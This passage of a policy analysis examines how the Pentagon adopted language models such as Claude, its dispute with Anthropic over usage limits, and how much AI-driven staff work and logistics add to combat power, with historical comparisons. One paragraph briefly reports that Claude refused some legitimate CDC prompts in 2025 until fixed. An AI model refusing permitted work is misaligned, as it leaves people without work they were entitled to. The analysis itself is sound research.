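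The refusal is weaker evidence of what the Pentagon planned to do with Claude. An organisation that never intends to do something may still reject a supplier's limit on it, either because it objects to suppliers setting any limits or because it fears that other suppliers will ask for the same. Politics may have mattered too. According to a source in Axios's *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026), senior defence officials had been frustrated with Anthropic for some time and welcomed the chance of a public fight. Lin likewise concluded that they wanted to make an example of the company. Any of these motives would have led to the same refusal even if the Pentagon had no plan for autonomous weapons.

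Anthropic risked a lot of money. It presented evidence that cancelled contracts could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Michael accused the company of using the negotiations for publicity, and a reputation for caution can help win customers.

Anthropic accepted uses of Claude beyond administrative work. Its terms for the Pentagon already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, and Amodei confirmed that he had no objection to the use his executive had asked about. The two sides agreed on most military uses and fought over a few others. They also kept working together elsewhere. In April, while the lawsuits continued, news reports said that the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency within the Pentagon, had begun deploying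 Anthropic's newer model, Mythos.

### Could anything keep a model in the office?

Separate networks are the most visible barrier between administrative and combat use, but the Pentagon is working to bring its suppliers onto the classified ones. On 1 May 2026 it announced agreements to do this with eight AI companies, including Google and SpaceX, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Warren Presses DoD for Answers on Military AI Contracts* (2026). In her letter to Hegseth, Warren (2026) complained that the Pentagon had given virtually no details of the contracts, so outsiders can't tell whether any of the companies kept their own limits on how their technology is used.

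Michael said that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved from Claude to other models by September. The Pentagon also plans to make leading models more widely available on its secret and top-secret networks, but limited computing power may slow this down. Harper reports that in September Stanley said the rush to put AI into everything "scares me", because neither the Pentagon nor industry has enough capacity.

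The expansion could make administrative use a more important route to combat use than it has been so far. Once everyone on a secret network has the same model, a planner who uses it for briefings can also ask it about targets without a new contract or security approval.

The limits that companies set look weaker on close inspection. Anthropic's two restrictions existed only as promises in a contract. The company can't see the Pentagon's prompts, and Claude Gov's monitoring software records risk scores that Anthropic can't read. A company that refuses to sell also can't stop others from selling. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, and within about six months he had moved Maven to two of them.

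Developers can set a firmer limit by training the model to refuse certain requests. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. The Pentagon seems to have wanted fewer such refusals. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that an expanded version of OpenAI's contract called for "minimal refusal rates".

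OpenAI says this was an early draft, that it rejected the phrase, and that the signed contract doesn't contain it. The Pentagon says no current contract does. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *美国防部被曝要求OpenAI提供特别版AI* (2026) that a government lawyer first confirmed the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. The request to the Pentagon had excluded drafts, and none of the released papers was labelled as one. It remains unclear what OpenAI signed, but the wording is good evidence of what someone in the Pentagon asked for.

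Reliability ought to matter more, because an error that is tolerable in a memo may not be tolerable in a strike. So far it has affected which jobs people give a model more than whether they use one. Staff were able to put Claude into Maven, even though Anthropic considered it unfit to control weapons, because people still had to approve each target. Similarly, the law forbids attacks on civilians whatever software is involved, but no American law bars an officer from asking a language model to sort a target list. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the Pentagon can rewrite it. An "any lawful use" clause therefore leaves the Pentagon with a good deal of control over what it may use a model for.

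### Can four companies support a rule?

Four cases are enough to refute a strict rule that administrative use must come before combat use. Claude was on classified networks before GenAI.mil existed, and it was used in two military operations without ever being added to GenAI.mil.

The four cases offer some support for the looser claim that a general model spreads across the Pentagon's work once it has arrived. All four companies reached agreements covering classified networks. If each had independently had an even chance of doing so, all four would have succeeded only one time in sixteen. But the cases aren't independent, because the same customer hired all four in the same summer and imposed the same contract clause, and the removal of Claude in wartime gave officials an urgent reason to bring in the other three. The evidence is therefore closer to one American case than to four independent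 ones.

No leading AI company has sold the Pentagon a model for office work alone over several years, so there is also no comparison case to show whether office use makes combat use more likely or merely happens alongside it. The dates would look much the same if the Pentagon had wanted language models for everything from the start.

Comparing units would be a better test than comparing companies. If administrative use prepares people for combat use, units that adopted GenAI.mil early should have started using the language tools in Maven sooner than similar units that didn't use GenAI.mil. The Pentagon could check this with its login records.

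## How much can faster staff work and logistics add to combat power?

Faster staff work can add a good deal to combat power when paperwork delays a force, but very little when units are waiting for something else, such as aircraft, fuel or missiles. Software that speeds up support work could free people for other jobs, shorten the planning of operations, or help a force keep fighting longer. The evidence is strongest for planning, although most of it comes from experiments and proposals.

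### Freeing people

The best-known claim comes from Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, who said in June 2026 that a model could draft in five hours a report to Congress that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time, according to DefenseScoop. Congress set 513 new reporting requirements in fiscal year 2000 and 1,429 in 2020, according to Pentagon figures cited by HSToday, a security news site.

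Suppose the Pentagon writes 1,400 reports a year, and the time needed for each falls from 200 hours to five. That saves 195 × 1,400 = 273,000 hours a year. At about 1,800 working hours per person, this is the work of roughly 150 people, or one in every 20,000 people in a workforce of three million. A model that wrote every report instantly would save the work of only about four more people.

Both inputs are uncertain. Michael was giving an example, not an average, and the 1,429 figure is for new requirements rather than reports sent. Older requirements that recur every year would raise the total, while shorter reports would lower the saving. The Pentagon would have trouble checking the estimate, because Congress's auditors at the GAO found that it had limited performance data on its reporting process. Faster drafting also wouldn't shorten the three to six months that, officials told the GAO,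 the responsible office could take just to identify what Congress had asked for.

Reports to Congress are a small part of the Pentagon's paperwork, so the total saving could be much larger. Rogelberg cites analysts who found that AI saves workers up to an hour a day. If the half a million people who use GenAI.mil nearly every day each saved an hour, the Pentagon would gain the work of 62,500 full-time staff, or about 2 percent of its workforce. But the same analysts found little or no gain in productivity across the economy, which they attribute to low adoption. People may also spend the saved time checking drafts or producing more paperwork.

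The hours saved help fighting units only if someone moves people or money to those units. A civilian who writes reports in Washington can't replace a missile crew, so the Pentagon would usually have to cut the post and spend the salary elsewhere. Cutting 150 posts that cost $150,000 each would free $22.5 million a year, enough for about 11 cruise missiles at $2 million apiece. Managers would have to give up the posts, and Congress would have to let the Pentagon spend the money on something else. Michael thinks only a handful of people read these reports, according to TechRadar's *‘Use GenAI.mil, do the best you can’*. If he is right, Congress could save more time by dropping some of them.

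Saved time adds to combat power more directly when the person who saves it already works for a fighting unit. A company commander who finishes evaluations an hour early can spend that hour training soldiers, without anyone approving a transfer. Transportation Command had a similar gain during the war with Iran. Its data chief told Vincent that a bot could summarise the previous day's movements, including how many were late, in about 15 seconds. Four or five people used to spend hours on this. Even if it took five people four hours each, the bot saves only two or three people's work a day, but those people were already in a wartime headquarters and had other work to do.

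### Two proposals for faster planning

In *Beyond Targeting*, published in July 2026, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco examine two planning jobs that they think software could transform. With Maven, 20 people in the Army matched a targeting cell of 2,000, and they ask whether a similar gain is possible elsewhere. The systems they propose don't exist, although some of the parts may be in development.

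One proposal is for keeping artillery supplied with ammunition. Maven lets the Army fire at targets faster, so its guns and launchers will run out sooner unless resupply speeds up as well. Planning a resupply now takes four steps:

1. Planners forecast how much ammunition units will need, using the planned targets, the pace of operations and the enemy's situation.
2. Units report what they have, what they have fired and what they expect to need over the next one to three days. These reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate.
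3. Staff check the figures, find out what is available along the supply chain, and write the order by hand.
4. Staff plan the delivery with the supply points, the transport units and the commanders whose areas the trucks will cross.

Maven already contains the planned targets, which are the most important input to the forecast. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco would add live stock counts from units and depots, so the software could keep a draft order ready for a commander to approve. They would also add a map of which routes are passable and safe, and the kind of scheduling software that delivery companies use. They expect the system to produce a delivery plan in minutes, which would give staff time to review it and try alternatives.

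The other proposal, for the 72-hour air tasking cycle, is much more ambitious. The last 24 hours of the cycle are the flying day, when aircraft carry out the plan.

| Stage | Hours before the flying day | Expected effect of the software |
|---|---|---|
| Setting objectives | 72 to 60 | Outside the study |
| Choosing targets | 60 to 36 | A large gain, because one shared list would replace separate spreadsheets and slides |
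| Matching weapons and allocating aircraft | 48 to 18 | People still match weapons to targets, but allocating aircraft might take a few hours instead of 12 to 18 |
| Writing and sending orders | 18 to 12 | Nearly automatic, apart from review |
| Between the order and the flying day | 12 to 0 | No change proposed |

The software could also make the plan easier to change. The target list locks 36 hours before the flying day, and adding a mission after that can mean moving aircraft that several other missions depend on. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, one of the two authors saw General Tommy Franks repeatedly frustrated by waits of three or four days to hit about two dozen known targets that had suddenly become urgent. Software that could rework the whole schedule in minutes would have helped him even if the normal cycle had stayed at 72 hours.

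Language models would do only a small part of this work, and most of any improvement would come from shared data and scheduling algorithms. Allocating aircraft is a scheduling problem, and companies such as FedEx and Amazon already solve similar problems with optimisation software. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco would use language models for text, such as special instructions for aircrews and versions of orders that leave out what an ally may not see. They keep the role narrow to limit the risk that the models invent facts.

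They consider data access the main obstacle. In one of their examples, a target requires four missiles, and a squadron has two available pilots and two F-35s that can carry two missiles each. The software doesn't show whether the pilots are qualified to use that missile, because the squadron keeps the record, so someone has to call and ask. A planner can't assign the mission without such records, though units often regard them as local administrative data.

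A major Pentagon review called for common data standards two decades ago, a deputy secretary issued further guidance in 2021, and Hegseth repeated the demand in January 2026. Commanders now get far better live data on intelligence and the location of their own forces, but data on ammunition stocks, truck drivers, spare parts and pilots' qualifications has improved much less. Units worry that others will misunderstand their data or find mistakes in it.

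Language models might help more with gathering data for a plan than with the planning itself, since they can extract figures from slides and spreadsheets that follow no common format. But a model can't read a file that its owner won't share, and if it misreads a stock figure, planners could send trucks to the wrong depot.

### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

Speeding up one part of a process helps only as much as that part's share of the total time allows. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Let p be the share of the original time that the faster part used to take, and s the number of times faster it has become:

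overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose staff work takes up 40 percent of the 72-hour cycle and software makes it ten times faster. The overall speed-up is 1 / (0.6 + 0.04), or about 1.56, and the cycle falls to about 46 hours. Doing the staff work instantly would save only about three more hours.

| Share of the cycle that software speeds up | Cycle if that work is ten times faster | Cycle if that work takes no time |
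|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 59 hours | 58 hours |
| 40 percent | 46 hours | 43 hours |
| 67 percent | 29 hours | 24 hours |

The bottom row shows roughly the most the air tasking proposal could achieve. The stages the software would speed up add up to 60 hours, but they overlap, so they occupy only the 48 hours from hour 60 to hour 12. Even perfect software would leave a 24-hour cycle unless commanders also set objectives faster and gave units less notice.

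The study's more specific estimates suggest a smaller gain. If allocation took three hours instead of 12 to 18, and writing the orders took one hour instead of six, the cycle would shrink by 14 to 20 hours, to between 52 and 58 hours. Producing target lists faster could shorten it further. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that a faster process rarely improves operations much unless commanders change who makes decisions and who checks them.

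The gain can be far larger when one clerical step causes nearly all the delay. On the first day of the war with Iran, Air Force Special Operations Command realised that its Reaper drones and other aircraft were in danger. Useful intelligence about the threats was top secret, and staff needed 20 to 30 minutes to get it to a crew. A small team built a tool that converts the relevant data to the lower "secret" level and delivers it to cockpits in two or three seconds. *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) reports that Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads the command, described the tool to senators in May.

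A drone flying at 200 miles an hour covers about 80 miles in 25 minutes, so a warning that arrives that late may be useless. Conley said the command's data indicated that the tool had saved "a lot of aircraft" in 60 days, but he gave no number and didn't explain how analysts had counted aircraft that were never hit. He also didn't say whether the "bots" used a language model. Still, this is the clearest public case of support work adding to combat power, and it closely resembles Farrell's example of editing secret documents for allies. A mistake could expose a secret source or leave out a missile battery.

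### What the Air Force has measured

The Air Force has tested planning software in a series of experiments called DASH. In three rounds in 2025, it compared people working without the software to either the software itself or people using it, on problems such as planning a strike or moving aircraft from a damaged base.

| Round | People | Software, or people using it | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
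| DASH-1 | The baseline | Twice as many problems handled, three times as many valid solutions | Software made errors about as often as people |
| DASH-2 | Three plans in about 16 minutes | Ten plans in about eight seconds | On par with people by the official account, but some plans wouldn't have worked |
| DASH-3 | About 19 minutes | Under one minute | 97 percent of the best tool's plans were valid, against 48 percent of people's |

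The first-round results come from an initial Air Force analysis that Breaking Defense reported. The Air Force wrote in an account published by its Air University that changing one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations in the second round from 70 percent to more than 90. Major General Robert Claude was more cautious in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). He described subtle errors, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather, which take more expertise to catch than obvious ones.

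The third-round comparison favours the machines in several ways, so their win is less clear than it looks. It sets the best tool against typical human performance, and Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* gives no scores for the other tools. Most of the people came from air operations and had to solve unfamiliar problems involving ships, space and electronic warfare. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) that they had to remember about 20 pages of new material under pressure. The winning company had reformatted all of that material so that its software could read it.

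The simulation also didn't fully include the weather, so organisers added effects such as airfield closures by hand. This may have given the tools less chance to repeat the sensor errors of the second round. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations but remained wary of language models that haven't learned military jargon. At least some of the tools probably used language models, but the published results don't separate these from other software.

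Even if the results held up in real operations, they would speed up only the writing of courses of action, which is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing an executable plan. If all 13 took equally long, making one of them 19 times faster would shorten the whole process by about 7 percent. The saving would be larger if this step took longer than the others or if developers automated more steps. Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for planning staffs to use.

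Checking takes time too. In the second round, two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent one minute on each would need five hours to read the solutions to one problem. If 70 percent were valid, 90 of the 300 would be invalid. Software can rank the solutions so that the officer reads only the top few, but the ranking then determines much of the decision.

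Suppose the software takes one minute to produce a plan and a careful check takes ten. The total is 11 minutes instead of 19, so the process is about 1.7 times faster, not 19 times. That would still be useful in a fight. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, called some of the outputs "80% solutions" and a good starting point, which is more consistent with a gain of that size than with the headline figures.

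### Keeping a force supplied

Harper reports that the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said in September that the Pentagon has underestimated how long past wars would last. His plan to link supply data back to manufacturers would be useful mainly as an early warning of shortages in fights of 90 to 180 days. A planner who learns in the first week that a part will run out in the third month may have time to order more, if a factory can make it that quickly.

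General Randall Reed, who heads Transportation Command, worries that an enemy with AI can study a predictable supply pattern and attack it. Commercial supply systems create such a pattern because they cut waste by delivering exactly what customers need on a regular schedule. In DefenseScoop's *AI to help make logistics less predictable and vulnerable to adversaries* (2026), he describes plans to vary routes at random, predict demand and send supplies forward before units ask for them. He says the obstacles to these plans are scarce data, flawed synthetic data and the need for computing power.

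Little of this requires a language model. Older predictive models can do the forecasting, as in many of the Defense Logistics Agency's projects, and optimisation software can choose the routes. RUSI warns that generative models could add risks to logistics, including a poor grasp of military policy. Language models help most with peripheral tasks where the information comes as text.

Transportation Command used language models, or something like them, for staff work and logistics during the war with Iran. Specialists working alongside its operators had 24 hours to deliver a first version of each tool, and they built about 33 apps in the first two weeks. One app scanned incoming State Department cables and picked out those that affected the command's work, such as changes in permission to use a base or fly over a country. Staff would otherwise have had to sort through hundreds of pages, and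 missing one cable could send an aircraft towards airspace that had just closed. Vincent reports that some of the apps are still in use, but there is no public estimate of how much more cargo arrived on time because of them.

Better information is of little use if there is nowhere to send the cargo. In April, Reed said that "smart" systems helped his staff see disruptions and develop options faster, but the options he described in DefenseScoop's *Transcom turns to AI-enabled logistics, data-driven planning as Middle East disruptions intensify* (2026) were physical. Aircraft flew through alternative airfields, the command spread its fuel across more places, and American forces in the Pacific and Europe sent help. *War on Iran forced U.S. Navy to reinvent at-sea logistics* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the Navy had to rethink how it supplied ships at sea after it lost access to fuel facilities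 in the region. Senators also warned that the war was further straining the command's ageing aircraft, according to DefenseScoop.

Supply would be harder in a war in the Pacific. Garvey, Lwin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Contested Logistics and the "Last Unmanned Mile"* that American forces couldn't count on reaching their own depots and supply lines there. A speaker at a hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) called the logistics network part of what makes the American military the world's best, and said China and Russia were deliberately targeting it. Hlad (2026) reports in *Can AI help the Marines simplify sustainment in the Pacific?* that the Marines are testing a "logistics decision engine" for a whole theatre of war. Better planning could be more useful in such a war, because a force that loses ships and depots has to replan constantly. But the data would be worse,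 because units under attack report late or not at all.

An enemy could make matters worse by feeding the software false information. Reed warns of "catastrophic decisions based on hallucinated intelligence", and supply errors can do serious harm even without enemy interference. Suppose software gets 98 of 100 convoys to their destinations an hour sooner but sends the other two to the wrong unit, delaying each by 48 hours. The force gains 98 hours and loses 96. That small net gain would matter little if one of the delayed convoys was carrying ammunition to a battery under attack.

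### Missiles and computing power

Faster targeting can make a force run out of munitions sooner. Suppose a force has 3,000 long-range missiles and receives five new ones a day. If it fires 100 a day, the stock lasts about 32 days. If better software lets it fire 200 a day, the stock lasts about 15. The force does more damage in the first two weeks, which may be the right choice if it can win quickly. If the war continues after the stock runs out, the force can fire only the five missiles it receives each day, however quickly it finds targets.

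The American bombing of Iran fits this concern. *Early Lessons of Epic Fury* (Hadley, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) reports that B-52 bombers began with long-range precision missiles and were carrying cheaper satellite-guided bombs by late March. Commanders may have wanted to save missiles, but they may also have destroyed enough air defences for the bombers to fly closer. Either way, a force that controls the air can make its missiles last longer by switching to such bombs, though it would have much less freedom to do so against China.

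Software can also make missile stocks last longer. Michael says AI can help commanders use fewer resources by comparing the weather with the positions of American and allied forces to choose the best time for a strike. If better choices saved 10 percent of the missiles in the slower example, the stock would last about 35 days instead of 32. AI might also speed up the design of new weapons, another use Michael mentions, but they wouldn't add to the stock until factories built them.

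The software itself creates a shortage of computing power. Because secret work needs its own clouds, the Pentagon can't borrow spare commercial capacity in a crisis. It has to buy enough in advance for the busiest days of a war, when every headquarters will want answers at once. In the June remarks that DefenseScoop reported, Michael said electricity supplies and local opposition to data centres might hold the Pentagon back. Money for its "AI Arsenal" would ease the shortage only after contractors had built and connected the new machines.

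Headquarters near the fighting also need a connection. A summary that takes 15 seconds in Illinois may not reach a Pacific island if an enemy is jamming the link. This is one reason the Pentagon wants computers in containers close to its troops. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco worry that leaders impressed by fast software will cut too many of the people who know how to do the work without it. A staff that had made those cuts and then lost its connection might plan more slowly than it did with spreadsheets.

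## When have enabling technologies changed the balance of military power?

Electricity and the computer were enabling technologies, and both eventually helped some armed forces more than others, so AI could also change the military balance as an enabling technology. The earlier effects took decades, and the inventor didn't always gain the most. AI may have its effect sooner, but most reasons for thinking so concern the software rather than the organisations that have to use it.

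### An enabler can still shift the balance

The political scientist Michael Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, compared AI with electricity and the internal combustion engine because AI, unlike a missile or a tank, has many uses. He was writing about narrow AI, such as a program that can only play the board game Go. The comparison fits language models better because one model can do many jobs.

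Horowitz described two ways in which AI could change the balance of military power as an enabler. If military uses stay close to commercial ones, many countries will be able to copy them, and going first will bring little lasting advantage. This happened with railways in the 19th century, because companies built dense networks to ship goods and no army could keep a lead for long. Horowitz thought AI could narrow the gap between the United States and China in the same way, which would change the balance at the expense of whoever was ahead.

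The other possibility is that the best military uses depend on secret research, or on more computing power than most countries can afford. Rich powers would then pull further ahead, and a rich power that failed to adopt AI would lose more.

Horowitz also argues that how a force uses a technology matters more than who invented it. The Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but at first wanted its aircraft mainly as spotters for battleships. The American and Japanese navies used carriers as mobile airfields and transformed naval warfare. Similarly, European armies got railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time, but Prussia was the first to combine them to move forces quickly.

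He expects armed forces to adopt AI most readily where it does not threaten anyone's status. Software that tags drone video does not affect the hierarchy, but a drone that can land itself on a carrier competes with pilots, and the US military declined to fund one. This helps explain why office uses spread so easily, and suggests that the uses with the largest effects may meet the most resistance.

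A narrower version of the "only an enabler" argument holds, because equal gains on both sides can cancel out. The machine gun helped attackers when only one side had it, but when both sides had it, along with barbed wire, it helped produce the stalemate of the First World War.

Some current evidence suggests that commercial technology narrows gaps in military power. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) describes how a soldier can destroy a $5 million tank with a commercial drone carrying a $500 payload. In June, CNAS (2026) also warned that the United States won't have the advantage in drones and AI that it once had in stealth and precision weapons. But cheap drones are a poor guide to the most capable language models, which few companies can afford to train.

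### Broad effects, long delays

Economists call electricity, the steam engine and the computer general-purpose technologies. Such a technology keeps improving, has uses almost everywhere, and needs changes in other technologies and in organisations before it pays off. Ding and Dafoe (2023), in *Engines of power*, apply this idea to armed forces. Jeffrey Ding is a political scientist, and Allan Dafoe worked at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. They call the process a "general-purpose military transformation" and expect it to have three features:

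- Its effects are broad, with many improvements in communications, supply, intelligence and weapons instead of one war-winning device.
- Some effects are indirect, because more productive factories can make more and better weapons.
- The largest effects come late, after forces have retrained and reorganised.

They also predict that the advantage will go to forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry, because most of the engineers, money and uses are in the civilian economy. This conflicts with Horowitz's first possibility. They argue that easy access to a technology doesn't mean that laggards will catch up, just as buying one electric generator doesn't electrify an army. If the strongest forces also have the strongest industries behind them, the existing balance may become more entrenched.

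Their evidence is the history of military electricity, beginning with the dynamo (an electric generator) in 1866 and the transformer in 1886. Armies and navies got searchlights, telephones, radio and electrical equipment for firing guns. Many people at the time had expected electric weapons. An 1889 article imagined machines that would give enemy soldiers electric shocks, and a 1911 magazine predicted that by 1950 guns would be as obsolete as the bow and arrow.

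Mundane enabling technologies became powerful when combined. On the dreadnought, the battleship that changed naval warfare before 1914, electrical communications and range finders let officers direct all the heavy guns centrally and fire accurately at long range. British radio intelligence later helped track German submarines.

| Use | When it became possible | When it became common or important | Delay |
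|---|---|---|---|
| Electric power in American factories | 1880s, after the dynamo and the light bulb | 1920s | About 40 years |
| Radio in the US Navy | 1899 | About 1914 | 15 years |
| Radar | 1888, when Hertz found that radio waves reflect | Second World War | About 50 years |

The Navy's delay had little to do with the equipment. Senior officers opposed radio because they thought it threatened their authority aboard ship.

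Armed forces also had to adapt to civilian industry. Before 1898 the US Army used direct current in its coastal forts while commercial suppliers were moving to alternating current. Maintaining separate systems became expensive, and the Army gradually accepted the commercial standard. It also struggled to keep electricians, because a sergeant earned about $40 a month and a civilian with similar skills earned about $100. The Pentagon similarly turned to civilian industry when it replaced its in-house chatbots with commercial models.

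### Why Russia fell behind

Russia had isolated successes with military electricity but couldn't electrify its forces as a whole. Its electric mines damaged two British ships in the Crimean War, and in 1904 it jammed Japanese naval radio. But Russian industry had too few skilled workers and relied on imported transformers and measuring instruments. Ding and Dafoe calculate that Russia took until 1930 to match Britain's 1910 electricity production per person.

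At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones, and its operators lacked the equipment and knowledge to encrypt their messages properly. The Germans learned the Russians' marching orders and captured 100,000 men.

Russia was poorer than Britain in general, so Ding and Dafoe check their explanation against submarines, a narrower technology of the same period. Russia did much better there, with 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war and the world's first submarine minelayer, launched in 1912. It could build good submarines with a small group of skilled engineers, but it needed a whole industry to electrify its army.

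The comparison between Britain and Russia supports their theory but doesn't prove it. The two countries fought the First World War on the same side, so the gap between them shows which adopted electricity better but can't show which would have won a war between them. Germany gained from Russia's poor communications at Tannenberg and still lost the war. Electricity's effect on industry is also hard to isolate. American factories built more than 250,000 aircraft in the Second World War, and electricity made that kind of mass production possible, but so did oil, steel and a homeland out of reach of enemy bombers.

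Russia's Lancet attack drones may be a modern counterpart to its electric mines. The U.S. Army War College's *Constraint Breeds Lethality* reports that Russia built them under sanctions, using smuggled Western chips, and claimed a hit rate of 77.7 percent by mid-2024. Horowitz could cite them as evidence that technology spreads no matter what governments do. Ding and Dafoe could answer that one good weapon doesn't give Russia a broad AI industry.

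### What dull adoption can tell an observer

If Ding and Dafoe are right, the early stage of a military transformation would look roughly like hundreds of thousands of people drafting memos with Gemini. They expect AI to matter more in communications, decision support, intelligence and logistics than in weapons. They would also pay more attention to how many engineers can adapt ordinary models to particular military jobs than to who has the best model.

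Widespread office use is therefore not evidence against a later shift in the balance of military power, but it is only weak evidence for one, because a technology that only ever saved office time would be used the same way at this stage.

The political scientist Daniel Drezner raises a related objection to Ding's later book on economic power in Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025), *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He argues that the theory works only in hindsight, because nobody can be sure in advance which technologies are general-purpose. Ding replies that researchers can look for early signs, such as by counting how many fields have patents that use a technology's vocabulary. The objection carries less weight for language models because they already have so many uses. A harder problem is that the theory allows 40 years before the main effects appear, which makes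 it almost impossible to refute in 2026.

### Good data and clear goals

The economist Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay, whose sceptical 2023 article applied a similar argument, think the kind of work matters as well as the time available. They say a decision needs data, a prediction, a judgement about what matters, and an action. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), they argue that machine learning makes predictions easier to produce, which makes good data and clear judgement more valuable. Both are often lacking in war. Their earlier essay, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), sorts military tasks into four groups, which can now be compared with events.

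| Data | Judgement | What they expected | Their example | The record by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | Clear | Machines can take over | Logistics and administration | Heavy use for documents, but patchy supply data |
| Plentiful | Difficult | People and machines work together | Intelligence and planning | Staff search and plan with Maven |
| Sparse | Clear | Automation is risky | Targeting errors | An outdated record led to the strike on the school in Minab |
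| Sparse | Difficult | People do better | Strategy and command | Politicians and commanders still set the aims |

The record fits their groups fairly well, but the groups don't correspond to office and battlefield tasks. Logistics belongs among the easy tasks only if the data are good, and the Pentagon's supply data often aren't. The bombing of Iran was unusually orderly for combat, since the attackers controlled the air and had collected targets for years. An enemy better able to jam, hide and deceive would be a harder test of the argument.

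Goldfarb and Lindsay also expected a clever enemy to change the problem that the AI had learned to solve, so wars might drag on without a clear result. The war with Iran has dragged on, but this is weak evidence for their prediction because the wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan did too.

Part of their argument is out of date. They wrote before ChatGPT and treated AI as a machine for making predictions. They thought a machine could take over a decision only if people could specify in advance what it should do in each situation. A language model can apply a loosely worded instruction to a case that nobody foresaw, so officers can now hand over more decisions than they could in 2020. But there is little public evidence about how well the models apply such instructions in war.

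They also expected AI to make people more important, because more predictions would leave more judgements to make. In the Army's Maven exercises, the members of the tiny targeting cell still made the decisions, and many of the people they replaced had presumably been gathering and passing on information. The cell's small size therefore may not contradict this expectation.

War Room (2026), an online journal of the US Army War College, published a different objection. It argues that people may slow down or spoil decisions that machines must make very quickly, so that a team of people and machines does worse than the machines alone. This worry is plausible for shooting down incoming missiles, but it applies much less to an air plan that takes 72 hours.

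### How a force fights

In *Military Power*, the defence scholar Stephen Biddle argues that better technology and larger numbers can't explain victory unless we also consider how armies use them. He argues that success in major land battles since 1917–18 has depended mostly on what he calls the modern system, in which troops use cover and concealment, spread out, suppress the enemy with fire and manoeuvre in small units. An army that does this well leaves fewer targets for even a very fast targeting system to find.

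On Biddle's view, a language model adds to combat power only if it helps a force fight better, for example by helping a headquarters coordinate units that have spread out. It can't replace the training that teaches those units to hide and move. His argument is about land warfare on continents, so it is a less reliable guide to a naval and missile war in the Pacific.

Drones now dominate the battlefield in Ukraine, which might seem to contradict him. Defense.info's *The Drone Wars and the Impact Force* argues that they dominate because the front has barely moved for years. Drone operators can't cover every route in advance when the enemy is free to manoeuvre. If that is right, the same drones would have less effect in a more mobile campaign.

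Biddle and the theorists of general-purpose technology can both be right. Armies take a long time to learn new ways of fighting, which is one reason new technologies take so long to affect the military balance. The Modern War Institute's *Modern War Journal* (2026), published at West Point, warns that "technology absent doctrine creates vulnerability". Aircraft carriers illustrate Biddle's point, because the British had them first but still fell behind in using them.

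### Computers for supply and air defence

Computing is the closest precedent for language models, and the US military tried it for planning and combat at almost the same time. In June 1947 the Army's air arm, soon to become the Air Force, set up a group later named Project SCOOP. The air arm's planners had struggled to deploy large forces in the Second World War (U.S. Air Force, *Analysts recall pioneering scientist*). They worked by hand, so they couldn't make late changes that required a lot of recalculation (INFORMS, *Air Force Salutes Project SCOOP*, 2007).

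SCOOP's chief mathematician, George Dantzig, found a way to state the planning problem mathematically, now called linear programming. A planner chooses the amounts x₁ to xₙ of various activities, none of them negative, in order to

maximise c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ

while keeping within a limit for each resource i:

aᵢ₁x₁ + … + aᵢₙxₙ ≤ bᵢ

Here c is the value of one unit of an activity, a is how much of a resource that unit uses, and b is how much of that resource is available. Suppose a large aircraft carries 20 tons of cargo and burns 10 tons of fuel, and a small one carries 12 tons and burns 4. Each needs one crew, and there are 16 crews and 100 tons of fuel. Ten large aircraft would use all the fuel and deliver 200 tons, while 16 small ones would use all the crews and deliver 192. The best plan is six large and ten small aircraft, which deliver 240 tons. Dantzig's simplex method finds such plans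 by moving from one extreme combination to a better one until no improvement is possible.

Real planning problems were much bigger than the computers could handle. In 1951 a computer needed 18 hours to solve an Air Force deployment problem with 48 equations and 71 variables. The UNIVAC that the Air Force accepted in the Pentagon basement in June 1952 could handle 500 variables. A model of the whole Air Force's plans had about 900,000 variables, because it covered 25,000 activities over 36 periods. SCOOP could solve models of that size only by using simpler equations and giving up the search for the best plan.

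Civilian companies then did much of the later development of the method. Oil companies began using it around 1952, airlines led its development from the mid-1980s, and manufacturers have used it for global supply chains since about 2000. Alex Orden, a mathematician who had worked on SCOOP, said in 2007 that the project's 1950 vision had finally come true. Air Force staff were still keeping target lists in spreadsheets in the 2020s, even though the Air Force had invented the mathematics for its own planning.

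Linear programming did move from supply to weapons. The U.S. Air Force's *Nomination of the United States Air Force for the 2017 INFORMS Prize* (2017) reports that Air Force analysts used a linear program in the 1980s and 1990s to compare possible nuclear exchanges. It also includes a rare measured case of office analysis adding to combat power. Better project management cut the time C-5 transport aircraft spent in the repair depot from 360 days to 160, which returned five aircraft to the fleet.

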